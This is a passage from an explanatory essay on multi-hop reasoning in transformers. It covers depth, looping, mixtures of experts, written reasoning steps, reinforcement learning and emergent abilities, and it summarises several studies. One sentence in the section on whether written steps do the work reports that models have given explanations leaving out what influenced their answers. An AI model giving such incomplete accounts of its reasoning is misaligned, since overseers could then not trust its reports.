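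In the proof, two people answer the question together. Alice has the relations, and Bob has the name. A transformer reads from left to right, so Alice must process the relations without knowing the name. Bob can then use only what attention carries forward from her part of the question. At each of the last four tokens, each of the H heads in each of the L layers carries d values of p bits, for a total of 4LpdH bits. This message must let Bob answer correctly for any name he might have. For some sets of relations, a chain of k hops can map names to answers in so many ways that the message needs at least k/2 bits. Therefore 4LpdH ≥ k/2, which gives the formula.

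The bound is extremely loose, though. With 768 dimensions, 12 heads and 16-bit values, as in a small GPT-2 model, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle any chain in the experiment. Adding width would satisfy the bound just as well as adding layers, and the proof assumes that attention does not depend on the name. The proof shows that the requirement grows in proportion to k in the worst case, but the patching results are much better evidence that a real model uses a layer or two for each hop.

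The task was also simpler than ordinary reasoning because each fact always came up at the same hop. Yao and colleagues arranged the people in five tiers, with every link leading to the next tier up and every question starting at the bottom. The model could therefore store each fact once, in the layer that used it. In ordinary text, the fact that spiders have eight legs might be useful at the first hop of one question and the third hop of another. A transformer that works through its layers in order may then need several copies of the same fact, so longer chains could require more storage as well as more layers.

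### Depth without more parameters

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so it doesn't need copies. Researchers can also use it to test the hypothesis, because looping adds depth without adding parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared each looped model with two ordinary models, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same depth.

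On simple tasks, accuracy depended almost entirely on depth. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer model scored 0%, the same layer run 12 times scored 99.6%, and a model with 12 separate layers scored 100%. Another task required 32 successive jumps back through a sequence of letters. One layer scored 49.0%, the same layer run six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%.

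A model can make 32 jumps in six layers, rather than spending a layer or two on each hop, because the jumps in this task depend only on letters in the prompt. It can combine neighbouring jumps in parallel, then combine the results, doubling the distance covered each round, so five rounds are enough for 32 jumps. Facts stored in the weights are harder to combine this way. To merge "teacher" and "instructor" before processing a name, the model would have to compute the result for every person it has stored facts about.

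Saunshi and colleagues also trained ordinary language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. The table shows average scores on four groups of tests.

| Model | Questions from memory | Questions about a given passage | Maths word problems | Following variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
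| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The last column covers problems such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", where the prompt contains everything the model needs. On these, four layers run six times did better than 24 separate layers. On questions that had to be answered from memory, looping the four layers closed only about half the gap between the 4-layer and 24-layer models. Depth therefore helped reasoning more than recall, as expected if recall depends mainly on storage.

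However, looping also improved recall, probably because finding a stored fact takes computation too. In another version with 12 separate layers, the researchers repeated only a block in the middle. This version scored 11.0 on questions answered from memory, almost as high as the 24-layer model, which has twice as many layers to store facts in. So the earlier loss of recall came partly from the choice of layers to repeat.

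Reasoning also improved without any change in depth or number of parameters. Saunshi and colleagues trained another 24-layer model with an extra rule that pushed blocks of layers to have similar weights. The rule raised the score on maths word problems from 29.3 to 36.4, and the score on questions answered from memory slightly, to 12.5. Applying similar operations repeatedly seems to help in itself, although the researchers do not know why.

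*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) later showed looping working on a larger scale. Its model has 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and runs its layers four times. It scored 78.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 72.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, Qwen3 led 73.2% to 67.4%. The pattern is the same, but the evidence is weaker because the two models had different training data and because models usually write out their steps on GSM8K.

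The looped model's MMLU score rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with three, then barely changed with a fourth. It fell slightly when the model ran more loops than it had used in training.

### Parameters without more depth

A mixture of experts does the reverse of looping, adding parameters without changing depth or width. It replaces the single feed-forward part in each layer with several, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters can therefore grow much faster than the number active for any one token.

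In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained mixture-of-experts models to memorise phone books of invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total number of parameters, even when only 2 of its 64 experts were active for each token. One mixture with 42 million active parameters memorised more than an ordinary model with ten times as many.

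The researchers then trained models to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 50 points, and tested them on new networks. Adding experts helped little on this task, but widening an ordinary model consistently improved its accuracy.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that adding experts cannot always help a single-layer model determine whether a path of exactly two links joins two points. This is a two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt. Attention has to collect the relevant links into one vector before an expert can use them. If the vector is too narrow to hold enough information, no number of experts can recover what is missing. All the models in the route-finding experiment had 12 layers, so they lacked width rather than depth or storage.

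A similar pattern appeared in models trained on 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on knowledge tests depended on the total number of parameters. On commonsense and maths tests, mixtures of experts did worse than ordinary models with the same total, and the number of active parameters mattered more. Larger mixtures also had a bigger gap between their scores on maths problems they had trained on and on new ones, which suggests they relied more on memorised solutions.

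Adding experts improved recall more than reasoning, which suggests that reasoning doesn't depend mainly on storage capacity. But two of the tests that Jelassi and colleagues counted as knowledge tests, HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, include questions that combine several facts, and the average score across the knowledge tests depended on total parameters. More storage may therefore help a model reason about stored facts, if only because the model is more likely to know all the facts a question requires.

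Among models that predicted text equally well, mixtures of experts, which have extra storage, did about as well as ordinary models on reasoning and better on knowledge.

### Associations that get in the way

Some stored associations can make a correct answer less likely. Given "Madrid is located in", the open model Pythia-1B assigns 50% probability to "the" and only 8% to "Spain". In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) simplified some of the model's feed-forward weight matrices with an existing method that keeps only the strongest patterns in each matrix. The probability of "the" fell to 3%, and that of "Spain" rose to 30%.

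The same change helped the model use names from the prompt. For prompts such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the change raised the probability of the right name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the".

A two-layer model trained from scratch suggests how this happens. In its training sequences, the word after a trigger word was half the time a word from earlier in the sequence and half the time the same filler word. The model learned the filler first and stored it in a feed-forward layer. When Chen and colleagues removed that layer, the model gave the word from the sequence with a probability of about 98%. They also proved, for a simplified model, that a feed-forward layer can learn the filler from a few examples, while attention needs a number proportional to the vocabulary size.

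On GSM8K, simplifying the weights of Microsoft's Phi-3 raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example. With eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less with one example and lost more with eight. The additional examples may have strengthened the useful information in the prompt enough that simplifying the weights was no longer needed.

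"Spain" became more likely after Chen and colleagues removed the weights, so those weights cannot have been the ones that connect Madrid with Spain. They apparently stored a co-occurrence, that "the" often follows "in". The result therefore counts against the idea that every additional association helps a model reason, but not against the value of concept associations. The unaltered model's answer of "the" was also not really a mistake, since the model went on to write "the north of Spain". A clearer prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", also produced "Spain" without any change to the weights.

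### With every fact in the prompt

Allen-Zhu's two-hop birth-year questions do not require the model to have stored any facts, because the prompt contains every fact it has to combine. The best models he tested, transformers with 8 billion parameters, still answered only about half of the questions correctly, compared with a third for guessing.

The two-hop prompt is only seven sentences long. When a similar prompt stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them, every model scored at least 99%. But on the two-hop question, all the models except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of guessing. Asking about cities or colleges instead of birth years made no difference.

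A shortage of stored facts cannot explain these failures, and a shortage of layers is unlikely to. The 8-billion-parameter transformers had 32 layers, and Yao and colleagues trained a much smaller model that could follow a chain of four stored facts.

Allen-Zhu's explanation is that ordinary training text gives models too little practice at this kind of reasoning, so he recommends including examples of it early in training. In his earlier experiments, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned a more demanding multi-hop task almost perfectly when it had such examples throughout training. That model also had extra connections between neighbouring tokens, but these were not enough for the larger models to succeed on the birth-year question. His explanation agrees with Karmim and colleagues' finding that a model's ability to combine stored facts depended on what it had practised.

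However, the only models that did better than guessing were also the largest transformers in the study. Size may therefore help a model learn to combine facts from text that offers little practice at it, even if the benefit doesn't come from storing more facts. Allen-Zhu tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, before any of the further training that developers use to improve reasoning. Frontier models are far larger and get much more of both initial and further training. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, could usually follow four links through tables in its prompt in Greenblatt's test.

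## What written-out steps and reinforcement learning add

In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4.5 missed most two-hop questions when it had to answer immediately, but it answered nearly all of the test's questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Its weights and layers were the same both times, so the difference must come from the writing.

### What a written word changes

Writing out steps adds depth because the model runs through all its layers again for each new token. If a model with 32 layers writes 50 tokens before its answer, it makes 51 passes, which allows a sequence of up to 1,632 dependent layer computations instead of 32. Looping also adds depth, but a model that writes can add as much as the question needs.

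Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites 2024 theoretical work by Li, Liu and colleagues, who concluded that a chain of thought lets transformers solve inherently serial problems. These problems are hard for a shallow network working in parallel because each step needs the result of the last. This kind of theory describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

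Writing out a step also lets the model look up the next fact from a name in its input, which avoids the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected between a name's output and input forms. A written word carries much less information than an internal vector (at most 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, compared with thousands of numbers), but a name is enough to look up a person's birthplace.

### Overlapping neighbourhoods in the training text

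Written steps help only if the model has learned something accurate to write. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked which kinds of training text make written steps useful. They argue that most text is local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related topics and different documents overlap. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but typically doesn't describe the city's climate, which is on the page about Paris. A model can learn from such text how topics that appear together affect each other, but it has no direct evidence about topics that never do.

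If A affects C only through B, a model can still work out how A affects C from the two local relationships:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A), summed over the values of B

Suppose half of all gardens are damp. Damp gardens have many flies 90% of the time, and dry ones 10% of the time. Gardens with many flies have many spiders 80% of the time, and other gardens 20% of the time. Some texts discuss damp and flies, others discuss flies and spiders, and none discusses damp and spiders together. The chance that a garden has many spiders is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, if it is damp, and 26% if it is dry.

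A model that answers directly has no training examples in which damp and spiders appear together, so it may give the overall rate of 50% for both gardens. A model that writes about flies first will write "many flies" nine times out of ten and then estimate 80%. One time in ten it will write "few flies" and estimate 20%. These estimates average 74%, which is correct.

A single written chain gives either 80% or 20%, and neither is right. In experiments by Prystawski and colleagues, written steps gave larger errors than direct answers with only one or two samples, and smaller errors when averaged over more than three.

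They also proved that the chain has an advantage in a simplified case, where each variable depends only on the one before it and training pulls every estimate partly towards even odds. The ideal model then learns a mixture of the truth and even odds for pairs it has seen together, and only even odds for other pairs. If each local estimate about the gardens were 90% truth and 10% even odds, the chain would give 69% for the damp garden, much closer to 74% than the direct answer of 50%. Errors build up with length, so after ten such links only 35% of the mixture would be truth.

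The researchers generated networks of 100 variables, each with a value of 0 or 1, and 100 random links through which some variables influenced others. They then trained a ten-layer transformer on a million samples from one network. Each sample listed the values of one variable and some of its neighbours. For each network, the researchers picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables that were not directly linked, and kept the two variables in each pair out of the same sample. They tested the model on these pairs.

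The model estimated these relationships much more accurately when it first wrote out the values of intermediate variables. It did about as well when it chose the variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help, so the extra computation alone cannot explain the improvement. Writing out intermediate values also didn't help much when each training sample contained nearly all the variables, or when the way variables were grouped in the samples didn't match their real influences on each other. For related pairs that did appear together in training, direct answers were already almost perfect.

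The model that was trained on local text and wrote out its steps also needed less training. It reached its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens, whereas a model that saw all the variables together, including the test pairs, and answered directly needed about 650 million tokens to match it.

These results suggest a modified hypothesis, in which the model reasons from stored local associations and chains them together by writing out the steps. Under this hypothesis, the associations can be simpler. The model here learned how often certain values appear together in a fixed format, which is closer to co-occurrence than to concept association. Accurate local statistics were enough because the model could write down each result and continue from there.

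The modified hypothesis also gives model size a smaller role. Prystawski and colleagues got very similar results from models with between 4.5 million and 87 million parameters, so the larger models needed the written steps as much as the smaller ones did. A model with fewer than 9,000 parameters could not learn the task. But choosing a useful next step is much easier among 100 named variables than in ordinary language, where the step may be an abstract principle. The researchers left that problem for later work, and deeper associations could still matter there.

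### Whether the written steps do the work

A model could also work out the answer before it starts writing, then write steps that merely lead up to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" The models copied each equation, solved it and substituted the result into the next.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a digit from an internal vector, for every position and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe identified the final answer 17.9% of the time before the written steps began, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. During the written steps, accuracy rose to at least 97%. The pattern held in nine models with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters. Before the written steps, probes never identified the final answer more than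 26% of the time.

The value of B, which takes only one addition, was readable before the model started writing in 29% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The models may therefore have begun the first step early. The percentage did not vary consistently with model size. It was higher for the largest Qwen2.5 model than for the smaller ones, but almost the same for the Yi1.5 models with 9 billion and 34 billion parameters.

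Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to replace vectors with those from a problem with different numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer often changed when they replaced vectors in the written steps, but hardly ever when they did so in the original problem. Even "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, not on the original equation. Other model families also depended slightly on the original.

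The experiment favours the written steps because the text that the researchers held fixed while patching repeated every equation the model needed, so the model had little need to use the originals. The result shows that the answer depends on the steps when they contain everything relevant. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks may differ. They mention an earlier study in which a probe could predict the answers to some questions about sport and other common knowledge before the model wrote anything.

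Wang argues that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states, and that the written steps report only part of it. Some of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers used those states to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before it had finished writing, so they could stop it early with little or no loss of accuracy. In other studies, researchers improved a model's reasoning by strengthening a few internal features, without any written steps. Models have also given explanations that left out what had influenced their answers.

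Wang's own experiments had mixed results, and the margins were small. They compared methods that change the text, methods that change internal states, and methods that only add computation, with total compute held equal. Changing internal states worked best on GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school maths problems, by 1.9 points. Changing the text worked best on HotpotQA, by 2.3 points, but partly because the set-up made success depend on a written search plan. Adding computation worked best on harder maths, by 3.4 points. No method was clearly best on a programming test.

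In another test on GSM8K-Platinum, removing the relevant internal states was 4.9 points more harmful than corrupting the text. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text was 1.9 points more harmful.

The two papers can be reconciled, despite their titles. Each written step has to come from a pass through the layers, and Kudo and colleagues could read a value from the model's vectors a few tokens before it appeared in the text. So the model looks up or computes each result internally, then writes it down and uses the written version in the next step. On this account, "reasoning is latent" applies within a step, and the text matters most for carrying results from one step to the next.

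Written steps also help by giving the model more computation. Wang cites a study in which meaningless tokens gave much of the gain from written steps on some tasks. But when Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4 filler numbers, it performed far worse than a similar model that wrote out its reasoning, so the content of the tokens evidently matters for combining stored facts.

### Rewarding correct answers

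Developers now train models to write better chains with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common method called GRPO, which scores each solution against the others in its group:

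A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The reward r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore only build on solutions the model already finds sometimes.

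Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only made existing solutions more likely, the trained model should score higher at pass@1, and the original model should catch up as k grows.

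That is roughly what they found. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 2,000 competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

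The training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on single attempts at new problems, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On a 30-problem competition exam, a trained version solved 19 problems within the allowed attempts, while the original solved those 19 and four more. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could already produce them.

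With so many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck, so the researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest problems the original model had solved. Of the 25 they checked from a set of school maths problems, 24 had at least one valid solution. They found the same trend in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass all the tests.

The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't widen that range. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, allowing 256 attempts per problem (pass@256). Three finished slightly above the original model on new Omni-MATH problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The original model already solved 96.2% of MATH500, which left little room for improvement.

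Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve, at every value of k tested. The training added no parameters, which is some evidence against the view that new reasoning ability comes from a larger store of associations.

### Combining learned functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine two skills it already had. Each skill was a function that changed a string of letters. For example, one function might reverse the string and another repeat it, turning "web" into "bew" and then "bewbew". Because the functions had meaningless names, these combinations could not have appeared in the model's original training.

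A blog post about the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), describes two stages of training. In the first, the researchers showed the model each function's definition and trained it to predict the function's output. In the second, they hid the definitions, had the model reason in writing, and rewarded it for correct final answers.

Rewarding the model on single functions did not teach it to combine them. When the researchers added some problems with two nested functions, the model improved sharply, including on deeper combinations than any it had practised. Ordinary training on its own successful solutions did not have this effect. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target, if the model had already learned the game's basic skills.

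The model had learned each function and could write down the first result, yet it still could not reliably use that result as the input to the next function. The modified hypothesis must therefore also require that the model has learned to use its writing in this way.

Yuan and colleagues also dispute the evidence from pass@k. They argue that the original model catches up with the trained model only on problems it could already solve fairly often. In their experiment, it caught up on problems with one function and partly caught up on those with two, but the trained model kept a large lead on those with three or more, even after many attempts.

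This lead does not prove that the model learned something new, because more reliable steps could produce the same pattern. Suppose training only raised the chance of getting each step right from 20% to 80%. On a two-step problem, the untrained model would succeed on 4% of attempts and almost always find the answer at least once in 256 attempts. On a five-step problem, it would succeed on 0.03% of attempts and find the answer at least once in 256 attempts only 8% of the time, while the trained model would almost always find it at least once.

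The result for single functions is better evidence for their view. Practising the functions separately did not help the model combine them, as it should have if reliability were the whole explanation. The model seems to have learned how to join steps. However, the reward could have an effect only if the model combined two functions correctly at least occasionally, so the original model probably had some ability to do this. Whether the trained ability counts as new depends partly on how "new" is defined.

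### Where the ability to combine comes from

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how much the model must be able to do beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, support Yuan and colleagues. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training only on successful solutions helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

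*Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer fed into the next. This training helped considerably if the model's earlier training had included chains of two, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

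The models' different starting points may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a general language model on chains of two, which it had some chance of getting right. A model that has never practised combining problems may fail every attempt at chains of three or more. GRPO provides no training signal when all the attempts in a group receive the same failing score.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) attributes even more to the earlier examples. Ma and Anand trained four open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to write small programs. A handful of examples without shortcuts taught the models to combine operations, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. This resembles Karmim and colleagues' finding that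 two-fact sentences worked much better when they left out the bridge, since a model can learn to chain only from examples it can't complete in an easier way.

The results are more consistent on the limits of training skills separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practising only the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

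Even after successful training, some combinations remain harder than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose trees had unfamiliar shapes. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes. If they had learned a fully general way to combine calculations, trees of the same depth should have been about equally difficult.

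### How much current results depend on writing

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 helped make reinforcement learning with checkable answers prominent, and both write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Yue and colleagues mainly credit this training, done at large scale, for such models' progress in mathematics and programming. The reward depends on the final answer, which the model reaches through the text it writes, so the training mostly shapes how it uses written steps.

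Recent models depend less than older ones on writing out steps for short chains, but no model in Greenblatt's test did clearly better than chance on four hops without doing so. Competition maths problems often need far more than four dependent steps, so models that do well on them probably rely heavily on written-out steps.

It is difficult to measure how heavily models rely on written reasoning, because users cannot switch it off in some leading models. Reinforcement learning on written solutions may also have changed what a model can do in a single pass. If so, the model's score without written steps would not show how well it would have reasoned without that training.

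## How stored associations could produce new behaviour at scale

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without making the model larger. The emergence claim, by contrast, is that as models get larger, their growing store of associations lets them do things smaller models cannot. But this store grows gradually, so a defender of the claim has to explain how it could produce an ability that seems to appear suddenly. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which would work just as well if the model stored only word patterns.

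### Arithmetic at 13 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of their curves shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. Adding and subtracting four- or five-digit numbers required the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

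The size at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the task. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did no better than chance, while Google's later PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages. They also mention that PaLM splits numbers into single digits, which is unrelated to how much a model can store.

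CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly intend both. Without those criteria, almost any skill that improves with size would count as emergent. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, whose ability would qualify because they couldn't play like that when they were five.

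The abilities a model gains with scale can be hard to predict. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model failed a test of word meaning called Word in Context, and suggested that its architecture or training objective might explain the failure. PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes they had proposed.

### When every step has to succeed

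Multiplication can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump. If a task has n independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

P(all steps right) = pⁿ

The table shows the result for five steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

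A model could show new behaviour at scale just by storing more facts. If each question requires five facts, a model that knows 95% of the relevant facts will answer far more questions than one that knows 60%, even if it is no better at reasoning.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If a model got every step right on 80% of the questions and every step wrong on the rest, each step would still be right 80% of the time, but the whole answer would also be right 80% of the time, not the 33% expected under independence. The curve is less steep when errors cluster in this way.

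The formula also assumes that the model can join the steps. Karmim and colleagues' small GPT-2 answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, so multiplication predicts 94% for two-hop questions, but the model got only about 1% right. Joining facts therefore has to count as a separate step, and one weak step can sharply lower success on the whole task. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time and a fifth succeeds 20% of the time, the whole task succeeds 16% of the time. Raising only the fifth step to 90% increases that to 73%.

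Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed a weak step of this kind in a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise. They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but left out some combinations, including small blue triangles. During training, they repeatedly asked the model for a small blue triangle and used separate classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of the result.

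When the researchers added the three scores, the model seemed to improve steadily. When they multiplied them, the result stayed low until around the 40th pass through the training data, then rose suddenly. Colour caused the delay. The model was drawing rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass, but most of the training pictures were red, and it kept producing red shapes for much longer.

This jump occurred during training, in a model of fixed size that generates simple pictures. It is good evidence that multiplication can make an ability appear suddenly, but weak evidence that multiplication explains the differences between small and large language models.

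Okawa and colleagues also describe a toy model in which a network has a fixed chance p of learning each of n basic abilities at every time step, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all of them by time t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a network has a 5% chance of learning each ability at each step, it will more likely than not have learned a given ability after 14 steps, all of a set of five after 40, and all of a set of a hundred after 97. The time needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of abilities in the set, so a network that keeps learning basic abilities would acquire ever larger combinations in quick succession.

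### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the same multiplication as an objection to emergence. They argue that many jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, while the models themselves improve smoothly. They start from the observation that prediction loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability of getting a single token right should rise smoothly too:

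p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If the metric requires all L tokens of an answer to be correct, the score is about p^L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply. If the metric counts wrong tokens instead, the expected count is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The last column of the table is an example, with steps in place of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the formula still gave curves of roughly the right shape.

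"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether an ability can seem to appear suddenly at scale because of how answers are scored. The test used four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the four- or five-digit answers had to be entirely correct, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly.

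Small tests add to the illusion because a model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, and so appear unable to do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, all four models scored above chance.

They also examined a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. This partly answers Wei and colleagues, who had argued that a lack of partial credit couldn't explain jumps on classification tasks. Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from zero to full marks. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the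 model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Du and colleagues reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that continuous metrics do not always remove the jump. They used two exam-style tests, MMLU and C-Eval, to evaluate models saved at different points in training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only once the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level. They therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. By this definition, size matters only because it lowers the loss, so a small model that reached the same loss through more training should also gain the ability.

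*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Such findings don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

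The objection makes little practical difference to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. CSET likewise says that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. A rise from 8% to 77% in fully correct answers could make a useless tool useful, even if the individual steps improved smoothly. A partly correct answer is more useful when the user can easily find and fix the mistake, as in a draft letter.

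The objection matters more to someone trying to anticipate new abilities. A developer who records only complete answers will see almost no improvement while accuracy on each step rises from 30% to 60%. Recording individual steps would let the developer estimate when complete answers will start to be correct. But researchers devised the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps, and CSET doubts that they could easily devise such metrics in advance for complicated tasks.

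If GPT-3's jump in arithmetic accuracy at 13 billion parameters comes from multiplying the success rates of individual steps, nothing special needs to have happened inside the model at that size. The jump then fits a gradually growing store of associations, but it fits equally well with anything else that makes each step more reliable, such as more layers or better data.

### Learning skills in order of use

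In the multiplication argument, every step improves gradually. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that the network learns each one whole. In this model, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and larger networks also learn less frequently used ones.

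This would explain why average performance improves so smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Suppose the second most common skill is used a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often. A model that has learned the first ten skills lacks the right one on about 5.8% of occasions. A model that has learned twenty lacks it on about 3.0%. In general, doubling the number of skills roughly halves the share of occasions that the model can't handle. If every skill takes up about the same room, this share also halves when the number of parameters doubles, which is a power law like those that researchers observe for prediction loss. (Real loss falls more slowly with size, which would require use to fall off less steeply than 1/k².)

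Meanwhile, the smaller model fails a test that depends on the fifteenth skill, and the larger model passes it. Partial credit would not smooth out this jump, because the smaller model has no part of the skill. A model can't do a task that needs several skills until it has learned the rarest of them. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this possibility a very interesting hypothesis.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted power law on toy datasets. For language models, they used gradients to sort the model's behaviour into skills automatically. They tentatively found that how often the training text uses these skills roughly follows the power law their theory requires. This is indirect evidence, because many processes produce power laws and the sorting method partly determines what counts as one skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how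 loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training.

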